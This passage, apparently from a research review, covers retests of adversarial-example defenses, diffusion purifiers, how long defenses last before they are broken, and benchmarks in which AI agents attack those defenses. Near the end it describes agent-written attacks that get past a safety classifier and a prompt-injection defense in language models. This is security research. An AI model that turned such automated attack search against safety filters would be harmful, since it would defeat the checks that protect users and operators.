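| Ensemble diversity, one version | 34.0% | 1.02% | 32.98 | 97% |
| Adversarial interpolation training (Zhang and Xu) | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 | 47% |
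| Hidden-space restriction (Mustafa et al.) | 32.32% | 0.28% | 32.04 | 99% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 31.4% | 0.00% | 31.40 | 100% |
| Ensemble diversity, another version | 30.4% | 0.00% | 30.40 | 100% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, another model | 58.6% | 29.35% | 29.25 | 50% |
| Feature scattering (Zhang and Wang) | 60.6% | 36.64% | 23.96 | 40% |
| Sensible adversarial learning (Kim and Wang) | 57.23% | 34.22% | 23.01 | 40% |
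| Jacobian regularization (Chan et al.) | 15.5% | 0.26% | 15.24 | 98% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss with adversarial training | 55.0% | 43.48% | 11.52 | 21% |

Six of the 13 defenses kept about 1% accuracy or less on retest. The other seven, most of them variations on adversarial training, kept between 18% and 44%. Their papers claimed that they beat ordinary adversarial training, but all seven were less robust than Madry et al.'s model. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that these defenses lost their entire claimed gain too.

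A fall in points also understates the failure of a defense that claimed little. Chan et al. claimed 15.5%, so their defense could fall by at most 15.5 points, and it lost nearly all of them. The gap between the two groups is much less clear when the fall is measured as a share of the claim. A CIFAR-100 model by Rice et al. is in the group with small falls because it lost only 9.15 points, but that was a third of its 28.1% claim. The Max-Mahalanobis model with adversarial training is in the group with large falls but lost only a fifth of its claim.

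The highest claims were the least reliable. Four of the five highest claims for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 fell by 24 to 40 points on retest. Only two of the next fourteen, which ranged from 46% to 58%, fell by more than 10 points. This is expected, because a weak test can put a model at the top of a ranking, but five models is a small sample. Zhang and Xu's defense had the highest claim of the 25 models at this budget and came 17th on retest. A model by Alayrac et al. rose from 9th to 2nd. Mustafa et al.'s defense lost 32 points but stayed 23rd, because the models ranked near it also lost much of their claimed accuracy.

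The often-quoted figure of 13 models leaves out randomized defenses, which Croce and Hein tested separately. These did much worse, with seven of nine results falling by more than 10 points and a median fall of 22.6 points. The nine results come from only six models. Three of those models appear at two budgets, and their claimed figures are approximate because the original paper gave only plots. Including the randomized defenses gives 20 falls of more than 10 points in 58 results, or 34%, and raises the median fall to 5.4 points. The rate is almost the same when counted by paper, as 12 of the 35 papers had at least one model that fell by more than 10 points. Conference reviewers had rejected two of those 12 papers, including the one by Zhang and Xu.

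Later summaries sometimes exaggerate these results. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review combined with a testing tool, describes falls of more than 10 points "in most cases", but falls that large occurred in at most about a third of cases.

### Diffusion-based purification

One family of defenses has since gone through several rounds of retesting. These defenses use diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called DiffPure, which adds enough random noise to an input to drown out an attacker's changes. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

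Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable adversarially trained model. They also reported 81.40% under an attack that replaces the defense's gradient with an approximation, which let them compare DiffPure with earlier purifiers. Here too, the claimed accuracy depends on which figure is used.

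DiffPure is hard to attack because computing the gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation for the gradient. The gradient's accuracy then depends on the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed the gradient through a version of the denoising process with fewer steps. They ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent, averaging over 20 random draws at each step, and accuracy fell to 46.84%. They report a drop of 27.54 points from 74.38%, the accuracy under the same attack with the adjoint method. The drop is 23.8 points from the published 70.64% and 34.6 points from 81.40%. The result put DiffPure about 18 points below the adversarially trained model it was claimed to beat.

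*DiffAttack* (2023) used a different attack and reduced accuracy to 46.88% on the same type of classifier. On a larger one, accuracy fell from 71.29% to 45.31%.

Other researchers thought that even these attacks were too weak. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purifier, points out that Lee and Kim's shortcut does not compute the full gradient. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) notes that most evaluations purified the final adversarial image only once. DiffPure adds fresh noise each time, so an attacker who can resubmit an image gets more chances. If a defense labelled every adversarial image correctly 90% of the time, it would withstand ten independent attempts for only 35% of the images.

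Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) addressed both problems in *DiffBreak*. They found errors in earlier gradient code, including one where rounding made the forward and backward calculations run the diffusion model at slightly different time steps. They then ran corrected attacks under several definitions of success. The table gives results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Source | An attack succeeds if | Robust accuracy |
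|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One purification leads to a wrong label | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | One purification leads to a wrong label | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack* | One purification leads to a wrong label | 46.88% |
| Kassis and colleagues | One purification leads to a wrong label | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | The most common label in ten purifications is wrong | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any of 20 purifications of the final image leads to a wrong label | 30.86% |
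| Kassis and colleagues | Any of ten purifications, checked at every attack step, leads to a wrong label | 17.19% |

The three retests with a single purification agree closely. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images, so their 48.05% has a margin of error of about six points, and they ran only ten attack steps. DiffPure claimed its accuracy for a single purification, so the relevant fall is about 23 or 24 points. This is a partial break, since an ordinary classifier would keep almost no accuracy at this budget.

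The 17.19% figure is for a stronger attacker. It is 53 points below 70.64%, but most of the extra fall comes from changing the definition of success. Kassis and colleagues argue that the new definition is the realistic one, because someone trying to get past a spam or phishing filter can often retry as much as they like. They also acknowledge that any randomized defense fails if the attacker has enough attempts. The appropriate figure depends on whether the system limits retries.

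Kassis and colleagues also reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even when the defense took a majority vote over many purifications. The attack they used for this changes broad areas of an image smoothly and limits the visible difference, but not the change to each pixel, so the result doesn't refute the claimed accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. It does count against Nie and colleagues' broader claim that DiffPure can defend against kinds of attack it has never seen. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure under the same attack and much better results for a new purifier, but those come from the purifier's own developers.

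The accuracy of two other diffusion purifiers fell further. Lee and Kim reduced the accuracy of one, GDMP, from 75.59% under the approximate attack used in earlier evaluations to 24.06%. Kassis and colleagues got 19.53% with corrected gradients.

MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process, had the largest fall. Its reported accuracy under attack was 92.67%. The original attack had no useful gradient to follow, because the gradient has to pass through the guidance, which requires second derivatives that standard software leaves out by default. After Kassis and colleagues corrected this, only 2.73% of images were labeled correctly in all 128 purifications, and a majority vote over the 128 was correct for 25.78%.

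The 90-point difference between 92.67% and 2.73% again mixes two definitions of success, but the majority-vote result limits how accurate a single purification could have been. When the majority vote is wrong, at most half of the purifications were right. Average accuracy for a single purification was therefore at most 25.78% plus half of the remaining 74.22%, or about 63%, so the claimed 92.67% was at least about 30 points too high by that measure as well.

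### Why AutoAttack can overstate robustness

DiffPure's original claimed accuracy of 70.64% came from a test with AutoAttack, so a claim tested with AutoAttack can still be more than 20 points too high. AutoAttack follows the gradient it is given, and Nie and colleagues gave it an inaccurate one. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

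AutoAttack can also be weak against randomized defenses, even with a better gradient. With Lee and Kim's gradient, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under projected gradient descent. For the purifier by Yoon et al., the figures were 59.53% and 33.48%. A likely reason is that some of AutoAttack's components stop close to the border between two labels, where a little random noise can push the image back to the correct side. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests of randomized models for this reason. They averaged gradients over 20 draws and favoured cross-entropy, because an attack that keeps lowering the model's confidence in the right label is more likely to succeed on every draw.

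AutoAttack can also understate the fall for defenses whose outputs change abruptly. Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten starting points against k-Winners-Take-All, and it left 8.0% of 500 images correctly classified, compared with 20.44% in the standard run. The best known attack leaves 7.40%, which is 45 points below the claimed 52.4%, while AutoAttack found a fall of only 34 points. The falls in the 2020 retest are minimums, since stronger attacks could lower accuracy further.

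AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples on ordinary models too, because its search is limited. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes a program that builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding the one that improves the set most for its computing time. The resulting sets, which were not adapted to any model, were run on 45 top models from RobustBench and set a new lowest accuracy for 29. Talluri cites another attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models. These counts measure how often AutoAttack misses adversarial examples, but the further drop in accuracy may be as small as most of the gaps on RobustBench's main leaderboard.

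Retest results also depend on the attack software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that many robustness tests rely on unverified attack code, mismatched models or unequal computing budgets, and they built a benchmark that ranks existing implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions. AutoAttack remains the usual choice, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a new defense, still describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. AutoAttack's results are most reliable for models with usable gradients and no randomness.

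## How long defenses lasted before they were broken

An attack that breaks a defense exposes a weakness the model already had, so the time before the break measures how long readers could reasonably believe the defense's claim. Surviving for two years counts in a defense's favour if failed defenses were usually broken within a few months, but it means little if they often lasted for years.

No published study seems to have measured how long defenses last before they are broken. Some research on adversarial attacks uses survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, but it measures how long a model withstands a running attack program, not the time between a defense paper and its refutation. An estimate therefore has to start from the dates of the papers.

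### Starting and stopping the clock

A defense's lifetime can be counted from the date its paper was posted as a preprint, submitted, accepted or presented. The choice matters a great deal for the ICLR 2018 defenses. Athalye and colleagues posted their attacks on 1 February 2018, and the other dates come from ICLR's calendar.

| Clock starts at | Date | Days until the break |
|---|---|---|
| Submission deadline | 27 October 2017 | 97 |
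| Acceptance decisions | 29 January 2018 | 3 |
| First day of the conference | 30 April 2018 | −88 |

Counting from the decisions gives a lifetime of three days, which overstates the attackers' speed. Attacking nine defenses and writing a paper about it takes longer than that, and ICLR makes submissions public during review, so most of the work probably came before the decisions. Counting from the conference gives a negative lifetime, since the break came almost three months before anyone presented the defenses.

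The most sensible start for a defense's lifetime is its first public appearance, because from then on anyone can believe the claim or attack it. This is often a preprint. Madry and colleagues, for example, posted their adversarial training paper as a preprint in June 2017, four months before the ICLR deadline. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes ME-Net as broken two months after December 2019, but ME-Net's preprint dates from May 2019, so it lasted nine months.

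Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation on 14 November 2015 in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The method trains a network on the softened outputs of another network, and on MNIST it cut the success rate of one well-known attack to 0.45%. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) broke it 243 days later, on 14 July 2016.

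Carlini and Wagner found that distillation had made the network's internal scores about 80 times larger. The old attack used changes in those scores but ignored whether a change was big enough to affect the answer, and the larger scores made this flaw much worse. When Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 and made two other small changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation had added no protection against it.

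A month later, on 16 August, the same two researchers posted stronger attacks in a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Counting to that date gives the defense a lifetime of 276 days, which is a month too long because the July attack had already refuted the MNIST claim.

An attack also has to be valid to count as a break. The 2018 attack on SAP ran against a faulty copy of the defense, and a sound attack came only with the 2020 erratum, so SAP lasted either three months or at least 26 months, depending on which attack counts. When two teams attack the same defense separately, as happened with The Odds are Odd, its lifetime should end at the earlier attack.

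### Thirteen broken defenses

The table lists defenses whose first appearance and first break are both known at least to the month. Submission dates are conference deadlines. The table includes only defenses that were broken, so it can't show how long defenses in general last.

| Defense | First appearance | First public break | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 14 November 2015 (preprint) | 14 July 2016 | 8 |
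| MagNet | May 2017 (preprint) | 22 November 2017 | 6 |
| "Efficient defenses" (Zantedeschi et al.) | July 2017 (preprint) | 22 November 2017 | 4 |
| APE-GAN | July 2017 (preprint) | 22 November 2017 | 4 |
| Seven ICLR 2018 defenses | 27 October 2017 (submission) | 1 February 2018 | 3 each |
| Temporal dependency | 27 September 2018 (submission) | February 2020 | 17 |
| ME-Net | May 2019 (preprint) | February 2020 | 9 |

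The thirteen defenses lasted a median of 3 months and a mean of 5.3 months, with a range of 3 to 17 months. Dating SAP's break to the erratum would raise the median to 4 months and the top of the range to at least 26 months.

The start date for temporal dependency, the speech detector from the 2020 retest, is the deadline for ICLR 2019. This section includes only that defense and ME-Net from the thirteen in the retest, because Tramèr and colleagues give only a year of publication for the others, which is too coarse for measuring lifetimes of a few months. One of the thirteen dates from 2018, seven from 2019 and five from 2020. The five from 2020 were ICLR papers, and the attackers published before that conference took place, so their lifetimes are also negative when measured from presentation.

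Two more cases come from security conferences, but neither defense has a reliable date of first appearance. AI-Guardian appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2023, and a paper breaking it followed in July. Sabre, from the 2024 symposium, was broken two weeks before its scheduled presentation.

### One paper, many breaks

Four papers account for all thirteen breaks in the table. Seven of the thirteen lifetimes are identical because one team attacked seven defenses from one conference and published all the results on the same day. The median of the thirteen lifetimes is 3 months. Taking the median lifetime for each paper instead gives 3, 4, 8 and 13 months, and the median of those four numbers is 6 months.

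Neither median is clearly correct, because counting by defense gives ICLR 2018 more than half the weight, while counting by break paper gives defensive distillation as much weight as seven other defenses combined. The thirteen lifetimes clearly provide less information about how long a defense lasts than thirteen independent observations would, so a confidence interval that treated them as independent would be much too narrow.

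The way attackers choose their targets also limits how long the measured lifetimes can be. Carlini explains that the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study came from the previous two years, so a defense from 2016 could not have been included, however long it had lasted. The effect was stronger at ICLR 2018, where every defense had the same submission deadline and the attackers published once. The 97-day lifetime therefore depends on when one team finished its paper, and it would have been the same for all seven defenses whether they took an afternoon or a month to break.

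Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke three defenses in November 2017, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They set out to attack only the two named in the title, but added APE-GAN because it closely resembled MagNet. Both try to move an altered image back towards normal images before classifying it. APE-GAN's lifetime of four months therefore depended partly on the attack on MagNet.

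### Sabre, March to July 2024

The paper on Sabre, the 2024 security-conference defense with the impossible accuracy on MNIST, also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without an attack. Its authors replied that the defense removes noise from images and so improves accuracy. Carlini answered that, if so, returning every image unchanged would leave accuracy lower than the paper's attacks did, so those attacks must be very weak.

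Carlini found a mistake in Sabre's evaluation code. Sabre transforms each input before classifying it, and the code used a substitute gradient for that step, which weakened the attack. He fixed the mistake by editing one line, and Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

Carlini told Sabre's authors about his attack before publishing anything. They said their public code was incomplete and released a version with a component that the paper had not described. They said they had left it out because conference papers have limited space and the details were not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if the component was needed to stop his attack, the paper should have described it, and if it wasn't, Sabre was insecure as published.

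The added component rounded values, which calls for a substitute gradient, but this time the evaluation code didn't have one. Carlini added one, again by changing a single line, and robust accuracy fell below the baseline model's.

Carlini sent this attack to the authors around 25 March 2024. They answered that the repair was also incomplete and needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10, but they did not supply the code or describe the change. He emailed them six times and then asked the conference's program chairs to help, without result. He published both breaks on 6 May, about six weeks after sending the attack and two weeks before the conference.

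The authors sent new code on 24 and 27 May. It differed from the previous version by about 300 lines, and their paper described none of the changes. Carlini disabled one line, which brought accuracy back to 0%. He added this result to his paper on 27 May. On 4 June the authors produced a fourth version of the code. The final version of Carlini's paper, dated 1 July, reports four breaks and includes the authors' reply.

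For readers of the conference paper, Sabre's claim was broken on 6 May. The code must have been available by late March, because Carlini had broken two versions of it by then, so the original claim lasted at least six weeks. If each repair is timed separately, the code of 24 May lasted at most three days and the code of 4 June at most 27. Including such repairs in a table of defenses would lower the median survival time, although all of them were part of one failed attempt to save the same claim.

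### Counting the defenses that nobody has broken

The median lifetime of broken defenses underestimates how long defenses last, because those that hold out longest are the least likely to have been broken yet. For example, a defense published six months ago can be on a list of failures only if it broke within those six months. A defense published at the same time that will fail after three years is not on the list yet.

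Leaving unbroken defenses out throws away what they do reveal, and treating their present age as their lifetime invents a break that hasn't happened. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics, avoids both errors. It counts each defense for as long as somebody has observed it and then drops it from the calculation. At each time $t_i$ when a break occurs, let $n_i$ be the number of defenses that were still unbroken and under observation just before, and $d_i$ the number broken at that time. The estimated share still unbroken after time $t$ is

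$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

The thirteen broken defenses can be combined with the two from ICLR 2018 that stood. Cascade adversarial training passed its retest after three months, so it counts for three months. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training appeared in June 2017, and Croce and Hein's 2020 retest left it within about three points of its claim, so it counts for at least 30 months. (Under the strictest rule that small shortfall is itself a break, but it would come too late to change any row below.)

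| Months | Unbroken and observed just before | Broken at this point | Calculation | Estimated share still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 7 | 8/15 | 53% |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 53% × 5/7 | 38% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 38% × 4/5 | 30% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 30% × 3/4 | 23% |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 23% × 2/3 | 15% |
| 17 | 2 | 1 | 15% × 1/2 | 8% |

Eight defenses remain unbroken after the breaks at three months, but only seven are still under observation at four months because cascade adversarial training has dropped out. The estimated median is 4 months, the first time at which the estimated share of unbroken defenses is half or less. The median for the broken defenses alone was 3 months.

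One month is a small correction, but the set has thirteen failures and only two survivors because it began as a list of failures. The results would change quickly if the set also included some unbroken defenses, each observed for 24 months.

| Unbroken defenses added | Estimated median lifetime | Estimated share unbroken after 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8% |
| 5 | 6 months | 33% |
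| 10 | 17 months | 47% |
| 20 | Cannot be estimated | 62% |

With twenty unbroken defenses added, the share of defenses still unbroken never falls to half, so the data give no median time to a break. Every row uses the same thirteen known breaks, so the estimate depends mostly on how many unbroken defenses a study includes, and lists of breaks don't contain that number.

Adding every published defense without a known break would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Kaplan-Meier assumes that defenses that drop out of the data would have failed at the same rate as those that stay in, and that somebody would have noticed any failure. If nobody has ever attacked a defense, its 24 months without a break are unobserved, and counting them as survival makes defenses look far more durable than they are.

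Observation should therefore end at the last serious attempt to break the defense, as it does above for cascade adversarial training. But attackers rarely report failed attempts, so the date of the last serious attempt is often unknown, and defenses that survived are again missing from the data.

A proper study of how long defenses last would need to list them by date, before anyone knows which ones will fail, and then retest all of them at fixed intervals. Carlini's list of papers, which Waseda University now continues, could supply the starting dates. Someone would still have to pick out the defenses and match each with the papers that attacked it.

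### What the delay measures

Records of how attackers spent their time suggest that a long delay before a defense was broken usually doesn't mean it was hard to break. *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) shows Carlini's terminal as he breaks a defense accepted at CCS 2020, a leading security conference, in about two and a half hours. Tramèr and colleagues needed two months to break all thirteen defenses they studied, an average of less than five days each, although ME-Net had by then been public for nine months and temporal dependency for seventeen.

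The "efficient defenses" of Zantedeschi and colleagues combined training on noisy images with a cap on the signals inside the network. Carlini and Wagner ran their August 2016 attack against the defended network without modifying it, and it succeeded every time. The attack was published eleven months before the defense, so the defense was already vulnerable when it appeared. Attackers had to change images 20% to 30% more than for an ordinary network, but the changes were no easier to see.

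MagNet did take some work to break. The MagNet paper claimed security only against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the trained parts of the defense. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 networks to imitate those parts and looked for images that fooled the copies. Of these images, 99% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10 also fooled the real defense. MagNet lasted six months, perhaps partly because the attack was difficult, but as far as Carlini and Wagner's paper shows, the main obstacle was that nobody had yet built the copies.

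Much of the delay in most cases is probably the time before anyone tries to break the defense. Carlini wrote in 2024 that hundreds or even thousands of people could break such defenses, and that he was surprised not to see dozens of them racing to do it. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke a defense from one of the four top security conferences before he posted his own break. He excluded machine-learning conferences because they publish too many defenses. Even an obvious error may not be refuted quickly. Reviewers for the 2023 security symposium accepted a paper reporting that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change pixel values by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

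Lack of access to a defense's code can delay its breaking. Carlini and Wagner could not obtain the code for the "efficient defenses" and had to rebuild them from the paper's description. Rebuilding takes time and, as the SAP case showed, can produce a false break. With Sabre, the authors' code made it possible to find the error and test the correction by changing one line. When they withheld their next repair, nobody could test it for two months.

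Some of the delay comes from contacting a defense's authors before publishing the attack. The 2018 and 2020 teams both did this, but neither reports how many days it added. For Sabre, the private stage lasted at least six weeks, during which Carlini and Sabre's authors knew about a problem that the paper's readers did not.

Adversarial training is the main case where a long delay does seem to reflect how hard the defense is to break, because attackers said they had tried. In the slides for a talk, Athalye and Carlini (2018) challenged the audience to break Madry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10. "We were not able to break it at all," they wrote.

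## How much of the literature has been tested at all

Attackers have tried hard to break adversarial training, but for most defenses nobody outside the original team has reported trying. The closest thing to a full count of defenses comes from AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark of how well language models can attack them. To build it, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of papers for defenses whose code they could run, and reported how many papers remained after each stage of filtering.

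### From 612,495 papers to 46

They started with almost all the papers posted in that period to arXiv, a public server for papers that often have not yet been peer reviewed.

| Stage | Papers left | How they narrowed the list | What they discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 612,495 | | |
| Possibly about adversarial examples | Just over 10,000 | A simple text classifier | Papers on other subjects |
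| Possibly defenses | 1,652 | GPT-4o, a language model, shown a few examples | Papers on adversarial examples that did not seem to propose a defense |
| Certain defenses with code and distinct ideas | 211 | A search for links to code, then a check by hand | Papers without public code, papers that were not defenses, and near-duplicates |
| Defenses whose code runs | 46 | A few hours of work on each | 165 papers whose code they could not get to work |

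Carlini and colleagues cut 1,652 papers to 211 for three unrelated reasons and do not say how many they removed for each, so the 1,441 discarded papers include an unknown number of real defenses. Many of these were probably versions of adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues kept only a few of the dozens of versions that exist, because they differ in training but look the same to an attacker.

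The last stage removed 78% of the remaining papers. Most relied on software libraries too old to install, or lacked instructions for installing the code or training the model. Carlini and colleagues say they are not accusing these papers of error. A defense that needs a 2016 version of a library may be as robust as its paper claimed. But anyone checking the claim will have to rebuild the defense first, and the 2018 retest of SAP showed how that can go wrong.

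Even 46 is slightly too high, because the published list of papers includes two titles twice, one for a nearest-neighbour defense and the other for a defense based on label smoothing. Removing the duplicates leaves 44.

### Broken defenses as a share of the total

In the same paper, Carlini and colleagues write that later work has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. The five studies they cite cover 34 methods from 31 papers. Those 31 papers are 1.9% of 1,652, but neither 31 nor 1,652 is the right count for estimating how much of the literature has been tested.

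The figure of 1,652 overcounts defenses because Carlini and colleagues accepted a fairly high false positive rate to miss as few defenses as possible. It also includes preprints that no conference accepted, while the thirty are supposed to be peer-reviewed. Carlini wrote in 2020 that many of the defenses on arXiv have obvious flaws and never get accepted, and that this did not worry him. An attacker is unlikely to spend a week on such a defense.

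The figure of thirty is too low because the citation leaves out several well-known studies, including the retest of the ICLR 2018 defenses and the AutoAttack study by Croce and Hein. The table adds the missing papers and counts each one once.

| Where the break appeared | Papers |
|---|---|
| The five studies that Carlini and colleagues cite | 31 |
| ICLR 2018 retest | 7 |
| AutoAttack study, falls of more than 10 points, if no other study here covers the paper | 7 |
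| Seven others, from defensive distillation to Sabre | 7 |
| Diffusion purifiers (DiffPure, GDMP and MimicDiffusion) | 3 |
| Total | 55 |

This is still a minimum, since breaks that appeared only in a blog post or another paper's appendix are easy to miss. However, it is based on a broad definition of a break, which includes the test-time defenses that fell short by only a few points.

Fifty-five papers are 3.3% of 1,652, or 6.7% if only half of the 1,652 are real defenses. At least 211 of the papers are defenses, so the share cannot be above 26% unless the list of breaks is missing many. The true figure is probably much closer to 3.3% than to 26%, because the 211 exclude every defense without code and most versions of adversarial training.

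None of these percentages is the failure rate for published defenses overall. Dividing known failures by all published papers counts every defense that nobody has attacked as a success. The 95% from the pooled retests is biased in the opposite direction, because attackers chose most of those papers themselves. Both figures can be correct because attackers have selected very few defenses, and nearly all of those have failed.

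Outsiders have tested slightly more defenses than they have broken, because some survived. The retests described so far cover roughly 85 of the 1,652 papers, or 5%. RobustBench's main leaderboard lists 98 models, which would add at most 98 papers and bring the share to about 11%. Most of those models have been tested only with AutoAttack.

### How quickly new defenses arrive

Carlini estimated in 2020 that researchers had submitted between fifty and a hundred defenses to each of the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, or 150 to 300 a year in total. Some of these are probably resubmissions, so the number of different defenses is lower. The benchmark's 1,652 papers average about 165 a year, which is the same order of magnitude.

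The team that broke thirteen defenses in 2020 took two months. At that pace, a team working all year would test 78 defenses, fewer than these three conferences alone publish in a year, and would need about 21 years to get through the 1,652 papers.

For most defenses, peer review is the only outside check, and reviewers don't normally run attacks. Carlini thought too few reviewers knew how to judge a robustness evaluation. With so many submissions, he expected at least a few flawed defenses to be accepted because none of their reviewers happened to be an expert.

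### Handing the work to AI agents

If people can't keep up, programs might. AutoAdvExBench gives a language-model agent the code of a defense, the permitted budget and 1,000 images, and asks for 1,000 altered images that fool the defended model. The agent can write and run programs as it likes. Carlini and colleagues split the job into four steps, following what a human attacker would do:

1. Get the defended model to run, so that an image goes in and class scores come out.
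2. Make that computation differentiable, so that it yields a gradient.
3. Take one step along the gradient, to check that it points somewhere useful.
4. Extend this into a full attack with many steps.

The table shows how many of the 51 implementations each agent got through each step. An agent succeeds at the last step if it reduces robust accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy, which is accuracy without any attack, averages 85.8%. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini are OpenAI models, and the two Claude models are from Anthropic.

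| Agent | Model runs | Gradient | One-step attack | Full attack succeeds | Average accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 72.7% |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 76.6% |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 63.5% |

These counts are safer to use than the percentages in the paper's text, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure appears as both 13% and 17%, although six of 51 is 12%.

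The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded against 11 of the 51 implementations (22%). It failed on 20 at the first step, before any attack had begun, on 9 because it could not produce a gradient, on 9 because the gradient did not help, and on 2 at the final step. Most of the difficulty lay in getting other people's research code to work, though Carlini and colleagues caution that success at the middle steps is partly a matter of judgment.

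Two other results support that reading. None of the agents succeeded against any of the 16 implementations written for version 1 of TensorFlow, an old release of Google's machine-learning software. The agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of a separate set of 24 defenses, which Carlini and a colleague had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. Giving the agent the published paper that had broken a defense did not significantly raise its success rate.

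### What an agent's success or failure shows

Agents broke fourteen implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke eleven of them, and the other three were broken only when it ran in a mode that reasons at length before acting.

Eight of the fourteen are defenses that had been broken before: three versions of mixup inference, two versions of Sabre, MagNet, k-Winners-Take-All, and the purifier by Shi et al. Two more are named "Obfuscated Gradients", so they probably come from the attackers' own code for the ICLR 2018 retest. The retests described so far had no result for the other four: two detectors, a training objective called guided complement entropy, and a 2024 paper on whether ordinary training can produce robustness by itself.

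Even those four are only possible breaks that need follow-up. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they may have run some defenses with poor settings or in simplified form. The benchmark also allows every attacker the standard budgets, so a defense whose paper claimed robustness only to smaller changes could fail here even if that claim is true.

An agent's failure to break a defense is even weaker evidence of robustness. No agent made progress against the Max-Mahalanobis defense, which AutoAttack reduces to 0%. Some failures in the benchmark were correct, though, because several of its defenses are forms of adversarial training that keep more than half their clean accuracy under the best known attacks. Even a perfect attacker would therefore score well below 51 out of 51.

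### Agents since early 2025

The rates rose quickly. In the July 2025 ICML version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4, a newer Anthropic model, broke 30% of the real-world defenses. Their strongest ensemble of agents broke 37%, or about 19 of the 51.

Nobody seems to have published a run of the same benchmark with agents from 2026. The project's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Talluri's 2026 review still lists the gap between exercises and real code as unresolved, but it relies on the early 2025 figures, which are too old to be much evidence of what a current agent could do.

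The best 2026 evidence concerns language models. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write and improve attack programs by themselves. Each agent starts with 33 existing attacks and a script that scores any new one under a fixed computing budget. The agent proposes a change, runs it, reads the score and repeats this for about 100 rounds.

The best program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content, succeeded on 80% of 40 harmful requests not used to develop the attack. The best existing attack succeeded on 48%. Against a large version of Meta SecAlign, the best agent-written attack succeeded 100% of the time, even though it had never been tuned on SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.

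But the agents did much worse without the library of earlier attacks, and most of their progress came from recombining and tuning those attacks. The researchers also gave them working target models and a score to improve, so the agents skipped the steps where the image attackers had mostly got stuck. The test also covered only two defended models, a small part of the literature. *Claudini* nonetheless proposes making this kind of automated search the minimum test for any new defense, which seems reasonable for language models, where there is no equivalent of AutoAttack.

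A failed search for stronger attacks is hard to interpret. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for language-model agents, reports trying an automated adaptive attacker called AutoDojo on one combination of benchmark and model. AutoDojo hardly improved on the original attacks, so the developers left that setting out of their stress tests, noting that the result applies only to the combination they tried. AutoDojo may have been too weak to reveal anything. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that a crowd of people beat the team's automated search.

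### Could someone test everything?

The 2025 attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in model fees, depending on the model, so attacking all 1,652 papers once would cost about $840 to $6,200. The agent needed 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, a figure that could be for each defense or for all 75 in the benchmark. Even if it was for each, a hundred such machines would finish all 1,652 papers within six weeks. Newer agents may cost more per attempt, but probably not enough to make fees an obstacle.

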